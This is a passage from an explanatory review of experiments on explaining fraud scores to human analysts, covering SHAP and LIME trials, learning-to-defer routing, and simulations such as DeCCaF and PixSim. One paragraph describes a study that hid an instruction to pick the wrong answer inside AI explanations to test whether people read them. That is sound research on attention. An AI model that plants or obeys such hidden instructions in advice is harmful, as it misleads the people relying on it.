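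The conditional and counterfactual formulations were among the three that raised confidence most, but they were also the two that the neural networks estimated worst. In nearly half the counterfactual explanations, the feature shown as most important was not the one ranked highest by the reference calculation. The participants apparently did not notice, or at least the errors did not make them less confident. Because the experiment tested rough approximations of these two formulations, accurate versions might have had a different effect.

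Clearer explanations did not necessarily make people more confident. The joint-marginal version was the clearest but did not raise confidence significantly, while the filtered conditional version apparently did raise it, despite being among the most confusing. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend the marginal, joint-marginal and conditional versions for clarity, but warn that the conditional one inflates confidence. Only the joint-marginal version has strong evidence of being clearer.

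Developers often use automatic quality measures to choose between explanation methods, since these measures need no participants. One common measure is how quickly the model's prediction becomes less certain when the features that an explanation ranks highest are removed. Another is sparsity, which is higher when an explanation concentrates on a few features. In this experiment, none of the measures predicted greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower participants' confidence. The filtered conditional version scored best on three of the measures, but participants found it confusing.

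The screen may partly explain the result for sparsity. It showed four bars for every formulation, so participants could not see whether the remaining contributions were large or negligible. The measures also could not have predicted accuracy, because accuracy hardly varied between formulations. Even so, a vendor who cites a good score on one of these measures has not shown that the explanation is useful to an analyst.

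### The five professionals

In the regression, professional fraud analysts had a median decision time 12% shorter than that of the other participants, and their accuracy was about the same (odds ratio 0.94, 95% interval about 0.66 to 1.34). Four of the five datasets were outside the analysts' field, so this result does not show that experience of fraud review is no help. Because the regression gives one estimate for the analysts as a group, it also cannot show whether explanations affect professionals differently from other people.

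That would require separate results for the professionals, preferably on the card payments alone, and the paper reports none. Its appendix does say that professional analysts found the filtered conditional version confusing. Feedzai's *SHAP Value Function Evaluation*, the public release of the study's code and responses, describes analyses by type of explanation but reports no breakdown by dataset or profession. Its list of supported datasets includes the four public ones but not the card payments.

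Even with a breakdown, there would be few card-fraud reviews by professionals. If the reviews were spread evenly, about 750 concerned card fraud, or about 83 for each of the nine conditions, and professionals made only some of those. The main results therefore describe how a technically trained group judges risk in several fields, including card fraud.

### Faster with practice

The regression also included the logarithm of the number of cases a participant had reviewed. Median decision time fell by 21% for each one-unit increase in this logarithm. The paper does not specify the logarithm's base or scaling. If it is an unscaled natural logarithm, median decision time fell by about 15% each time the number of cases reviewed doubled. Accuracy did not improve significantly.

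This matters for the experiments at the retailer, where every analyst saw the data-only screen first and the score second. At the same rate of learning, the second of two equally long stages would be about a quarter faster than the first even if the screen had not changed. That gain is about as large as the 25% drop in the first experiment and larger than the 13% drop in the analysts' own time in the repeat. Those analysts already knew the review page, so they probably had less to learn than people using a new interface, but practice could still account for much of the time the score seemed to save.

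Practice cannot account for the slowdown with explanations. The explanations came after the score in both experiments, so practice should have made decisions faster. In the repeat experiment, however, decisions took longer with SHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. Practice may have hidden part of this delay, though tiredness remains a possible cause of the slowdown.

The mixed group's random order makes it a partial check on the retailer result. Explanations lengthened the group's median decision time by 0% to 16%, and only the increases with the zero and uniform versions were significant. At the retailer, the analysts' own time was 26% longer with SHAP than with the score alone. The mixed group's delay may have been smaller because it had fewer features to read and more practice at reading explanations. Neither group decided faster with an explanation.

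### Whether this is automation bias

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence without higher accuracy as a severe risk of automation bias. The warning is reasonable, but they did not measure this bias, because they did not count how often people followed the model when it was wrong.

Suppose a model is wrong about 20 of 100 cases. Without an explanation, participants follow it in 10 of those 20 and wrongly overrule it in 10 of the other 80, so they get 80 cases right. With an explanation, they follow it in 14 of the 20 and overrule it in 6 of the 80, which again gives 80 right, although automation bias may have become considerably worse. Participants might instead make the same decisions as before and only feel surer of them. The published averages for accuracy and confidence would look alike in both situations.

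Greater confidence can improve calibration if people had been too unsure of good decisions. One could test this by comparing how often decisions rated "strong" were right with and without an explanation.

One result suggests that participants and the model tended to be wrong on the same cases. The further the model's score was from the truth, the less likely participants were to be right, with an odds ratio of 0.19 for each unit of error. They may have followed bad scores, or the same cases may have been difficult for both. Participants were also less confident when the score was far off, so they had some sense that something was wrong. A stronger link between the model's errors and the participants' errors when an explanation was shown would indicate an effect of explanations. The analysis did not include that comparison, but it should be possible because the records contain the model's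 predictions and each decision.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) measured over-reliance on an AI's advice and found that interfaces with explanations increased it. Greater trust and a stronger feeling of understanding partly explained the increase. People who trusted the system more accepted more of its correct advice but also more of its wrong advice, and the two effects cancelled out. The example of 100 cases shows the same pattern. The finding makes the warning about confidence more credible, though it comes from a different task and kind of explanation.

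People may also gain confidence from explanations they have barely read. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports on 283 online participants who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants first decided alone, then decided again after seeing the AI's suggestion, in most cases with an explanation. Some explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people tested failed to follow it. In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice.

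Participants still improved, from 65.5% correct on their own to 72.3% with the AI, close to the AI's own 73%. They spent about half as long on the advice when it agreed with their first choice, and the hidden instruction appeared in a case where the advice always agreed. Perhaps they read explanations closely only when they had a reason to, such as disagreement. A score from the middle of the review band gives a fraud analyst no clear suggestion to agree or disagree with, so the analyst may lack that cue.

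### Pooled results from other fields

There are few fraud experiments, so it helps to compare them with results from elsewhere. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis, combines the results of many experiments. On average, people given an AI's advice and an explanation did better than people with no help, but explanations added little to the advice. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Experiments with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so weak studies may account for part of the small benefit.

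*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI's output came with an explanation had no significant effect.

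It did matter whether people or the AI performed better alone. In one set of experiments cited by Vaccaro and colleagues, people sorting photographs of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a fraud team stands to gain most from a score when its analysts outperform the model within the review band, where the model is weakest.

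Explanations did improve performance in another experiment. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, asked 4,302 people recruited online to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and those classifications were better with explanations. As in the pension experiment, the participants were lay people, who could learn something from an explanation.

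A newer and much larger meta-analysis also favours explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People gained more from AI that explained itself than from AI that did not (p = 0.002). But the two groups of results come largely from different experiments, which may differ in other ways, and the analysis did not correct for the number of factors it examined. It also excluded simple predictive models, the kind that produces a fraud score. A chatbot's explanation can contain facts and arguments that are new to the reader, which a feature attribution seldom does.

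Feedback may explain some of the disagreement. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded whether participants were told the right answer after each case. Only ten papers included a condition with this feedback. For experiments where the AI gave explanations, the table compares the performance of people working with AI to that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

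| Feedback on outcomes | Results | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Yes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn which ones to believe. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, and only 24 results involved both feedback and explanations, so this remains a promising hypothesis.

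If this is right, the lack of feedback in the two experiments at the retailer put explanations at a disadvantage. Feedback is only somewhat better in ordinary fraud work. Berger and colleagues point out that feedback helps people learn when it is accurate and prompt, and hinders them when it is noisy or late. Chargebacks arrive so late that the analyst has probably forgotten which features were shown in red.

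## Simulated analysts and the routing of cases

None of these experiments had more than five professional fraud analysts, whose time is expensive. At the retailer, testing one more explanation method on 500 payments would have taken the three analysts nearly seven hours, not counting escalations. Some researchers therefore replace analysts with computer programs, either to find out whether an explanation contains information that could improve a decision or to compare ways of distributing cases among a team. Simulations can help with both questions, but they can't show how a person reacts to a screen, because researchers specify how the programs react.

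### Looking for information in an explanation

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed simulated user evaluations, or SimEvals. The method has three steps:

1. Collect what a participant would see in each case, such as the data and an explanation, together with the right answer.
2. Train a machine-learning model to predict the right answer from that information.
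3. Test it on new cases, and compare it with a model trained without the explanation.

If an explanation makes the trained model much more accurate, it contains information that a person might also use. Chen and colleagues tested this with people recruited online, 20 in each group. In one task, participants judged whether a piece of furniture would be priced higher if it were longer. With LIME, the trained model was right 99.7% of the time and people 69.4%. With SHAP the figures were 64.9% and 41.4%, and with no explanation 60.3% and 48.6%.

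The simulation identified the one helpful method, but people did far worse with it than the trained model did. In pilot tests, participants struggled once an item had three or more features. Several also misread a positive importance score as meaning that a longer item would cost more. The trained model avoided that mistake because it learned from 1,000 examples how the scores related to the right answers.

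*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the retailer's payments. For each screen, the researchers trained a random forest on 1,000 payments to predict whether a payment was fraudulent, rather than to predict the analysts' decisions. The forest used the payment data, the score and, if the screen showed one, the list of six features. They tested each forest on the 500 payments that the analysts had judged with that screen in the repeat experiment. The table gives the Percent Dollar Regret, where lower is better.

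| Information | Retailer's model | Simulated analyst | Real analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and score | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

No explanation significantly improved the simulated analyst's results, and none had improved the real analysts' results. Martin and colleagues count this as initial evidence in favour of SimEvals, but it is weak because two small tests can easily both find no effect. The 90% interval for the simulated analyst without an explanation runs from 4.7% to 12.7%, which includes all the other simulated results. Martin and colleagues also chose the type of forest by its performance on the test payments, which probably makes all four simulated results look better than they should.

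The retailer's model does not use explanations, so its regret varies only because each screen had different payments. It did worst on the LIME payments, which suggests that the real analysts' poor result with LIME was at least partly bad luck.

Martin and colleagues also checked how well the simulation predicted individual decisions. They used AUC, which here is the chance that a payment the analyst declined ranks above one the analyst approved; guessing would give 0.5. The simulated analysts reached 0.68 to 0.73, no better than the 0.70 to 0.73 from ranking payments by the model score alone. Analysts therefore declined more often as the score rose, which is some evidence that they relied on it. But there is no matching figure for the data-only screen, so some of that pattern may come from analysts and the model reacting to the same details.

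### What a trained model cannot stand in for

One of the main benefits expected from explanations is that they draw attention to something the analyst would have overlooked. A SimEval cannot detect this benefit because its trained model already has every feature available for every payment. A null result therefore doesn't rule out that an explanation would help a hurried analyst, and the furniture task showed that a positive result doesn't prove it would.

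This limitation matters for Martin and colleagues' suggestion that analysts might save time by seeing only the score and a TreeInterpreter or SHAP list. They based it on simulations in which they removed the payment data and left only the score and the explanation. Regret hardly changed with TreeInterpreter (from 7.1% to 7.2%), rose somewhat with SHAP (from 8.1% to 9.7%), and rose significantly with LIME (from 10.3% to 15.2%).

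Martin and colleagues asked the retailer's three analysts to rate how much each feature mattered, from 0 to 4, to check whether such lists would suit them. The listed features averaged 2.1 to 2.2 as reasons to suspect fraud, but only 1.2 to 1.3 as reasons to think a payment legitimate, because the analysts considered many features about equally important for legitimacy. The researchers call the evidence mixed. The simulation also understates what an analyst would lose, because the simulated analyst used no information beyond its inputs. A real analyst who knows that an address is a student residence can use that knowledge only if the address is shown.

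Newer simulations include some human behaviour, but the researchers still decide what that behaviour is. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) gives simulated people a warm-up period followed by growing fatigue, drawing the size of both from preset ranges. Kesgin (2026), in *HCCD-DS v2*, simulates users who accept or override an AI's advice. Neither study measures how quickly a bank's own analysts tire or how often they would overrule a score.

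### Choosing who decides each case

Learning to defer means training a system to assign each case to the model or to a particular person. It developed from rejection learning, a simpler method in which the model hands over the cases where its predictions are uncertain, regardless of who receives them. Learning to defer also estimates how likely each person is to be right.

Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, give a simple formula for the expected cost of sending a case to a particular analyst:

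cost = λ × P(wrong decline) + P(missed fraud)

Here P means probability, and λ is the cost of a wrong decline divided by the cost of a missed fraud. Suppose again that a missed fraud costs four times as much, so λ is 0.25. Three alerts are waiting. If Maria reviews alert 1, there is a 12% chance that she wrongly declines it and a 5% chance that it is a fraud and she approves it. The expected cost is 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.08, where 1 is the cost of a missed fraud. The model would approve all three alerts, so its expected cost for each is just the chance of fraud. (All the numbers are invented.)

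| | Model | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Alert 2 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Alert 3 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Maria is the best choice for every alert, but she and Tom each have time for only one more today. A system that takes the alerts in order gives the first to Maria and the second to Tom, and leaves the third to the model. The total loss is 0.08 + 0.14 + 0.12 = 0.34. Giving alert 1 to Tom and alert 2 to Maria would reduce it to 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.28. Leaving all three to the model would result in a loss of 0.48.

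With hundreds of alerts, a computer searches for the assignment that minimises

Σ cᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is the expected cost if *j* decides alert *i*, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if *j* gets the alert and 0 otherwise. Each alert must go to exactly one decision-maker, and no analyst may receive more than their daily limit.

### Fifty synthetic analysts

Testing a system that routes cases requires knowing what every analyst would have decided on every case. No public fraud dataset recorded this, so Alves and colleagues at Feedzai created FiFAR (Financial Fraud Alert Review). It combines a million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, with the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts.

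Each synthetic analyst starts from the true label and gets it wrong with a probability that depends on the application:

- P(wrong decline, if legitimate) = σ(β₀ − α*s*)
- P(missed fraud, if fraudulent) = σ(β₁ + α*s*)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. *s* is a weighted sum of the application's features and the model score, with different weights for each analyst. The higher *s* is, the more likely the analyst is to approve the application. β₀ and β₁ set the basic error rates, and α sets how much the errors depend on the application.

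The 50 simulated analysts fall into four groups. Standard analysts use the score and about twelve features on average. Of the other three groups, one follows the score closely, another uses fewer features, and the third is more likely to wrongly reject older applicants. Across 300 scenarios, the researchers varied which analysts were available, how many were absent and how many cases analysts could take.

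They then compared three systems. The first, the model alone, had a total cost of 918. The second, a form of rejection learning, declined the highest-scoring 5% of applications, sent the next highest to randomly chosen analysts and approved the rest. The third, analyst-aware routing, used the cost formula to choose the analyst. The table shows the range of average costs across settings, using the optimised form of analyst-aware routing.

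| Team | Random analyst | Analyst-aware routing |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 746–768 | 765–789 |
| Standard | 731–742 | 773–788 |
| Follow the score closely | 813–816 | 783–810 |
| Use few features | 752–766 | 737–755 |
| Biased against older applicants | 712–736 | 682–714 |

Adding analysts always reduced the cost, but matching cases to particular analysts made the results worse for the mixed and standard teams. Alves and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate when each analyst would miss one. Routing worked better for the other three teams, perhaps because their behaviour was easier to predict. The team that followed the model's score closely gained least from human review, as one would expect if its mistakes overlapped with the model's.

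### A better routing method

A more successful follow-up, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), introduced a method called DeCCaF. It trains one model to estimate the chance of fraud and another to estimate whether a given analyst will be right about a given case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, keeping within each analyst's workload limit. Training needs only one analyst's decision per past case, which is all a fraud department normally has.

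They tested it on the same kind of applications with nine synthetic analysts and a model, each receiving about a tenth of the alerts. The alerts came from a separate model, set to flag either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications. One competing method, one-vs-all, trains a separate predictor for each analyst and sends each case to the highest-rated decision-maker with capacity left. Costs in the table are per 100 alerts, and a missed fraud counts as 1.

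| Legitimate applications flagged | λ | Model only | Random | One-vs-all | DeCCaF | Saving over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1% |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 | 15% |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 | 16% |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 15% |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 9% |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 | 19% |

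DeCCaF was clearly better than the alternatives in five of the six scenarios, and the result in the first was inconclusive. The paper reports an average saving of 8.4%, close to the average gain over one-vs-all in the table. Alves and colleagues conclude that modelling the whole team together helps. But DeCCaF also assigns cases in batches, while one-vs-all assigns them one at a time, and the example of Maria and Tom shows that batching alone can save money. The comparison does not separate the effect of modelling the team together from the effect of batching.

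A bank should not expect the same percentage savings. The synthetic analysts' errors follow a smooth formula, which is easier to learn than the habits of real people. In the scenario with λ = 0.057 and a 5% flagging rate, the synthetic analysts caught about 83% of the frauds and wrongly declined about 28% of the legitimate applications in the data used to describe them. Both rates are well above those of the retailer's analysts, who did different work. Alves and colleagues say that synthetic analysts cannot replace data from real ones.

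Missing labels are another obstacle, because a bank often doesn't know whether the applications its analysts declined were fraudulent, whereas the simulation had the true answer for every past case. DeCCaF also learned from about 2,900 decisions per analyst, and its advantage would be harder to achieve with someone new to the team.

Tests on real data are scarce and less encouraging. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) tested a standard two-stage form of learning to defer on medical images labelled by human experts. This form performed worse than a variant that also gives the expert optional guidance from the AI, particularly on the dataset with real expert annotations. Fraud also changes over time, and according to Pearson, Alves and colleagues in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, learning to defer performs poorly when new cases differ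 from the training data. They propose switching to another routing policy when the system's estimates become uncertain, and report better results in fraud detection.

Routing could also affect analysts' careers. If the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that person's error rate will rise and may exceed a weaker colleague's. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and comparing analysts on those. The same cases would supply fresh data for retraining.

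### When the queue has a deadline

The routing experiments limit how many cases an analyst can take but do not model how long each case waits, which matters greatly for instant payments. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Pix, the instant-payment system of Brazil's central bank. A bank may hold a suspicious Pix payment for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulator, the payment goes through if nobody has reviewed it by then. The money is difficult to recover afterwards; in 2025, the official scheme returned only about 9% of the value in accepted claims.

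The simulation compares several rules for sending payments to analysts. A fixed rule sends payments above a certain score to review and blocks those above a second, higher score. A queue-aware rule blocks nothing automatically but sends fewer payments to review when the queue is long. The table shows how much of the victims' money was lost and how many alerts expired before anyone reviewed them. With no intervention, 78% of the money was lost.

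| Analysts | Lost, fixed rule | Lost, queue-aware rule | Expired, fixed rule | Expired, queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13.1% | 22.0% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 22.4% | 19.0% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 29.0% | 24.4% | 58.7% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 34.1% | 31.9% | 77.2% | 11.7% |

With six analysts, the fixed rule did much better than the queue-aware rule, but its advantage disappeared as the team shrank. The queue-aware rule seemed to do better with four analysts, but ten new simulation runs did not confirm this. Scheduling the same total hours to follow the daily pattern of payments, instead of spreading them evenly, cut expired alerts under the fixed rule from 52% to 2%.

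These results make the effect of explanations on decision time more important. In PixSim, there are enough alerts to occupy five analysts. At the retailer, analysts themselves spent 26% longer per payment with SHAP than with the score alone. If reviews of Pix payments slowed by the same proportion, the alerts would need 6.3 analysts, and a team of six would fall behind. But the retailer's delay was only about 10 seconds, which would add 3% to a six-minute review and hardly matter. No experiment shows whether the delay at a bank would be closer to 26% or to 10 seconds.

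### The figures that banks have not published

PixSim closely matches Brazil's 2025 recovery rate, but Zeimarani and colleagues had to assume how well and how fast its analysts work because they found no public source. Their "review accuracy" is recall, the probability that an analyst refuses a fraudulent payment.

| Quantity | Assumed in PixSim | Retailer's analysts, with the score |
|---|---|---|
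| Recall, social-engineering scams | 55% | Not tested |
| Recall, account takeover | 85% | Not reported separately |
| Recall, false refund requests | 50% | Not tested |
| Recall, swapped QR codes at a shop | 60% | Not tested |
| Recall, all fraud | About 61%, at the assumed mix of fraud types | 49% |
| False positive rate | 3% | 12% |
| Time per review | Median of 6 minutes | Mean of 38 seconds, without escalations |

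The retailer's figures come from online card purchases, so they cannot simply replace the assumptions, but they suggest that the simulated analysts may be too good. The false positive rate probably matters least, because the ranking of the rules stayed the same even when each wrongly refused payment was ten times as costly in the simulation. Review time matters more, because if the median were nine minutes instead of six, a team of six could review only about as many alerts as a team of four can now.

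The figure for social-engineering scams is especially important because these make up 63% of the simulated frauds, another assumption without a public source. Analysts plausibly catch a smaller share of them than of account takeovers, since the real customer makes the payment. If analysts stopped only 30% of these scams instead of 55%, overall recall would fall from about 61% to 46%. The simulator also keeps recall constant through a shift, regardless of the length of the queue or what the analyst sees on the screen. To replace these assumptions, banks would need to measure review times and error rates for each type of fraud, with and without the score and the explanation, and at different points in the working day.

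## What analysts say about trust and preference

Researchers ask analysts what they think of a score or an explanation because a simulation cannot show this. At the retailer, the same three analysts answered questions during both experiments and gave interviews after the second, so researchers can compare their opinions with their decisions. Most other studies recorded opinions without measuring how well people decided.

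### Ratings at the retailer

In the first experiment, after each payment that came with an explanation, the analysts rated three statements about the explanation: that it covered all the relevant information, helped them decide faster, and was useful for the decision. Most answers were moderate, and many were neutral. TreeInterpreter received the most positive answers, especially on usefulness, though no two methods differed significantly on that statement. The analysts rated LIME significantly worse than SHAP and TreeInterpreter at helping them decide faster (p < 0.01 for both).

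The analysts rated LIME poorly for speed, and their decisions did take longest with it. Jesus and colleagues blame LIME's unpopularity on its repetitive lists, but none of the three statements the analysts rated was about variety, and the slower decisions are enough to explain the poor rating for speed. Repetition might also explain why the analysts agreed with each other most often when they used LIME, if its lists drew all three to the same few facts, but they reviewed too few of the same payments to tell.

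The second experiment makes the repetition theory less likely. It drew on the same set of payments, so LIME's lists were presumably about as repetitive as before, yet LIME got the best ratings of the three methods. The analysts were also faster with it than with SHAP or TreeInterpreter. The questions had changed, however. The analysts now rated their confidence and the quality of the available information from 1 to 5 after each decision.

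| What the analyst saw | Sure of the decision (5) | High-quality information (4 or 5) | Accuracy | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12% | 43% | 76.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 24% | 54% | 82.2% | 2.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 27% | 64% | 81.9% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 33% | 60% | 80.9% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 36% | 68% | 83.2% | 2.6% |

When analysts saw the score, their confidence doubled, accuracy rose and escalations fell, so their reported confidence was consistent with their performance. With explanations, confidence rose again, significantly for LIME and TreeInterpreter, but accuracy and escalations did not improve further. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that researchers should not judge explanations by how much users like or trust them. In the mixed group of 37, confidence also rose but accuracy did not.

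Part of the rise in "sure" decisions may reflect familiarity. If the analysts saw the screens in the order in which Amarasinghe and colleagues list them, which is also the order of the table, the share of "sure" decisions went up with every new screen. The analysts were not obviously overconfident, since even with LIME they were sure of about a third of their decisions and got more than four-fifths of all their decisions right. To tell whether they were overconfident, one would need to know how often the "sure" decisions were right.

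The placebo lists came last, so familiarity cannot explain why the analysts' stated confidence fell back to about the level reported with the score alone. They also rated information quality lower than with data only, although the payment data and the score were still on the screen. The analysts clearly recognised these lists as poor. Yet they asked for help less often, escalating only about 14 of 1,000 payments with placebos, compared with 43 of 1,500 with real explanations.

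Amarasinghe and colleagues infer that the analysts could tell reasonable explanations from unreasonable ones but could not use this to make better decisions. That is a little harsh, because someone who recognises an explanation as useless should ignore it and decide from the data and the score, and accuracy with the placebos was close to accuracy with the score alone. But the placebos still slowed the analysts down, which is harder to defend.

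### What the three analysts wanted

In the informal interviews, the three analysts described different ways of using the explanations. One used them to find parts of the data that deserved a closer look, and paid more attention to the explanations if they consistently matched past experience. Another stopped using them when they did not make sense, and reported working much faster that way. The third read each explanation carefully and checked it against the data, but expected to work faster if trust in the explanations grew.

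An average over three such analysts describes none of them well. The analysts themselves took longer per payment, on average, with every kind of list than with the score alone, so if one of them sped up by ignoring the lists, the other two must have slowed down by more than the average increase.

The delay might also be smaller in live work. One analyst found the experiment much less stressful than the real job because there were fewer payments to review in the time allowed. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that analysts did some of the checking only because they had time. With a busy queue, they might skip the lists, which would remove both the delay and any benefit.

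The analysts had several suggestions:

- Explanations should be easy to check against other parts of the payment data.
- They should show whether a reason fits the way the analyst or the team usually decides.
- They should come with a record of how accurate they had been for earlier payments.
- Everything important for the decision should fit into one window, without scrolling.

The analysts who asked for a record of accuracy probably need to know how often payments with a similar score and similar reasons turned out to be fraudulent, because an explanation can correctly show why the model flagged a payment even when the payment is legitimate.

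### Similar past cases

Weerts and colleagues had already built something similar for Rabobank. In *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, they describe a screen that plots an alert as a dot surrounded by similar past cases. The most similar cases appear closest to the alert, and each case's colour shows whether it proved fraudulent. If most of the nearest cases were false alarms, the analyst has a reason to doubt this alert too.

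Much depends on what counts as similar. Two payments may match in everything except that one is just above $10,000, and a model with a rule about that amount may treat them quite differently. Weerts and colleagues therefore tried comparing SHAP values as well as the features themselves, so that cases count as similar if the model scored them for similar reasons. The distance between cases *a* and *b* is

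d = √ Σ wᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of feature *i*, or its SHAP values, and wᵢ is a weight. The weight is 1 in the simplest versions. In two others, it reflects how important the feature is to the model, either in general or for this alert.

To test the idea, they simulated an analyst whose belief that an alert is fraudulent equals the share of frauds among the past cases, with closer cases counting for more:

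belief = Σ (yⱼ / dⱼ) / Σ (1 / dⱼ)

Here yⱼ is 1 if past case *j* was fraudulent and 0 if not, and dⱼ is its distance from the alert. Suppose the headphones payment's four neighbours are frauds at distances 1 and 2 and legitimate payments at distances 2 and 4. The belief is (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 67%, although only half the neighbours are frauds.

On the bank's fraud data and two of three public datasets, this belief usually ranked alerts better than the model's score. On the third public dataset, it did worse on average. Comparing SHAP values worked best in most cases, including on the fraud data, where the simulated analyst needed about 20 neighbours to beat the model.

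Four fraud analysts at Rabobank then tried the screen, which also showed the score and a SHAP explanation. They rated its usefulness at 5.64 out of 7 and, apparently, its ease of use at 5.96. (The text calls the second figure "perceived utility", but the survey covered usefulness and ease of use.) Their comments suggested that the plot visualized hunches they already had about which detection rules to trust. Weerts and colleagues therefore expect it to help most in cases where an analyst has no such hunch yet. They did not measure the analysts' decisions or compare the screen with another one.

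A real analyst might also read too much into so few dots. If similarity carried no information, 20 neighbours would include three frauds on average at the retailer's base rate of 15%, but by chance there would be five or more about one time in six, and one or none about as often. The colours are also only as reliable as the labels behind them. Weerts and colleagues recommend a separate colour for cases with unverified outcomes, and a merchant would need it for most of the payments it declined.

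### Dashboards for insurance fraud

In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (2018), Collaris, Vink and van Wijk designed two dashboards for Achmea, a large Dutch insurer, and showed them to five of its fraud experts. The company's model was used to detect fraud in sick-leave insurance. It combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each and was trained on about 40,000 policies, only 129 of which were labelled as fraud.

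One dashboard ranked the features by their contributions, calculated as in TreeInterpreter, and plotted how the score would change if a single feature changed. The other reduced the model's reasoning to a few if-then rules and showed how closely they matched the model. The experts were very positive and preferred the rules, which they found clear and concise. They liked the plots less, most of which were almost flat because the model relied on combinations of features.

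The contributions, the plots and the rules each pointed to different features as the most important. Collaris and colleagues were alarmed that this bothered neither the fraud experts nor the insurer's data scientists. Both groups trusted whatever explanation they saw, even when the researchers provoked them to question it. The experts also mistook the explanations for causes of fraud. Collaris and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do.

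Some of the rules were suspect because the insurer's systems had filled in missing data with numbers such as 9999, and the model learned from these as if they were real. Collaris and colleagues give the example of a condition that a sickness lasted less than 50 years, which only separates real durations from filled-in ones.

The retailer's analysts were more critical, since they gave lower ratings to the placebo lists. But a placebo list might include the seconds in a timestamp, which anyone who knows fraud can see is irrelevant. Achmea's experts saw plausible reasons that conflicted with each other. Experience helps analysts reject reasons that make no sense, but they can't tell from experience whether the model actually used a plausible one.

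Collaris and colleagues write that the dashboards dramatically sped up the search for fraud, but they report no decision times or error rates. *FraudAuditor* (2023), which describes a dashboard for finding groups of people who defraud a health insurer together, reports neither measure either. Six experts, four of them in fraud detection, explored the dashboard for 45 minutes and rated its method for finding suspicious groups 4 out of 5. They could change the detection settings, such as how many visits two people must make at about the same time to count as linked. Such control may well increase trust, but the evaluation did not compare the dashboard with a version that lacked it.

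### Investigators at banks and insurers

Most of what bank staff have said publicly about working with scores concerns money laundering. Like fraud analysts, money-laundering investigators close an alert or pass it on for deeper investigation. But the outcome of their work is a report to the authorities, and the bank rarely learns whether the suspicion was right.

*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) draws on 23 interviews at a European bank with investigators, the coordinators who distribute alerts, developers and others. The bank tested a random forest in two ways. In one, the model automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut the investigators' workload by about 20%. In the other, it labelled alerts as low, medium or high priority and left the decision to the investigators.

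Gerlings and Constantiou found no lack of trust in either version. This does not fit the assumption, common to much of the research on explanations, that distrust is the problem. For example, after discussions with experts at a European bank, Cirqueira, Helfert and Bezbradica (2021) started from the premise that fraud experts do not trust a model's predictions in *Towards Design Principles for User-Centric Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*.

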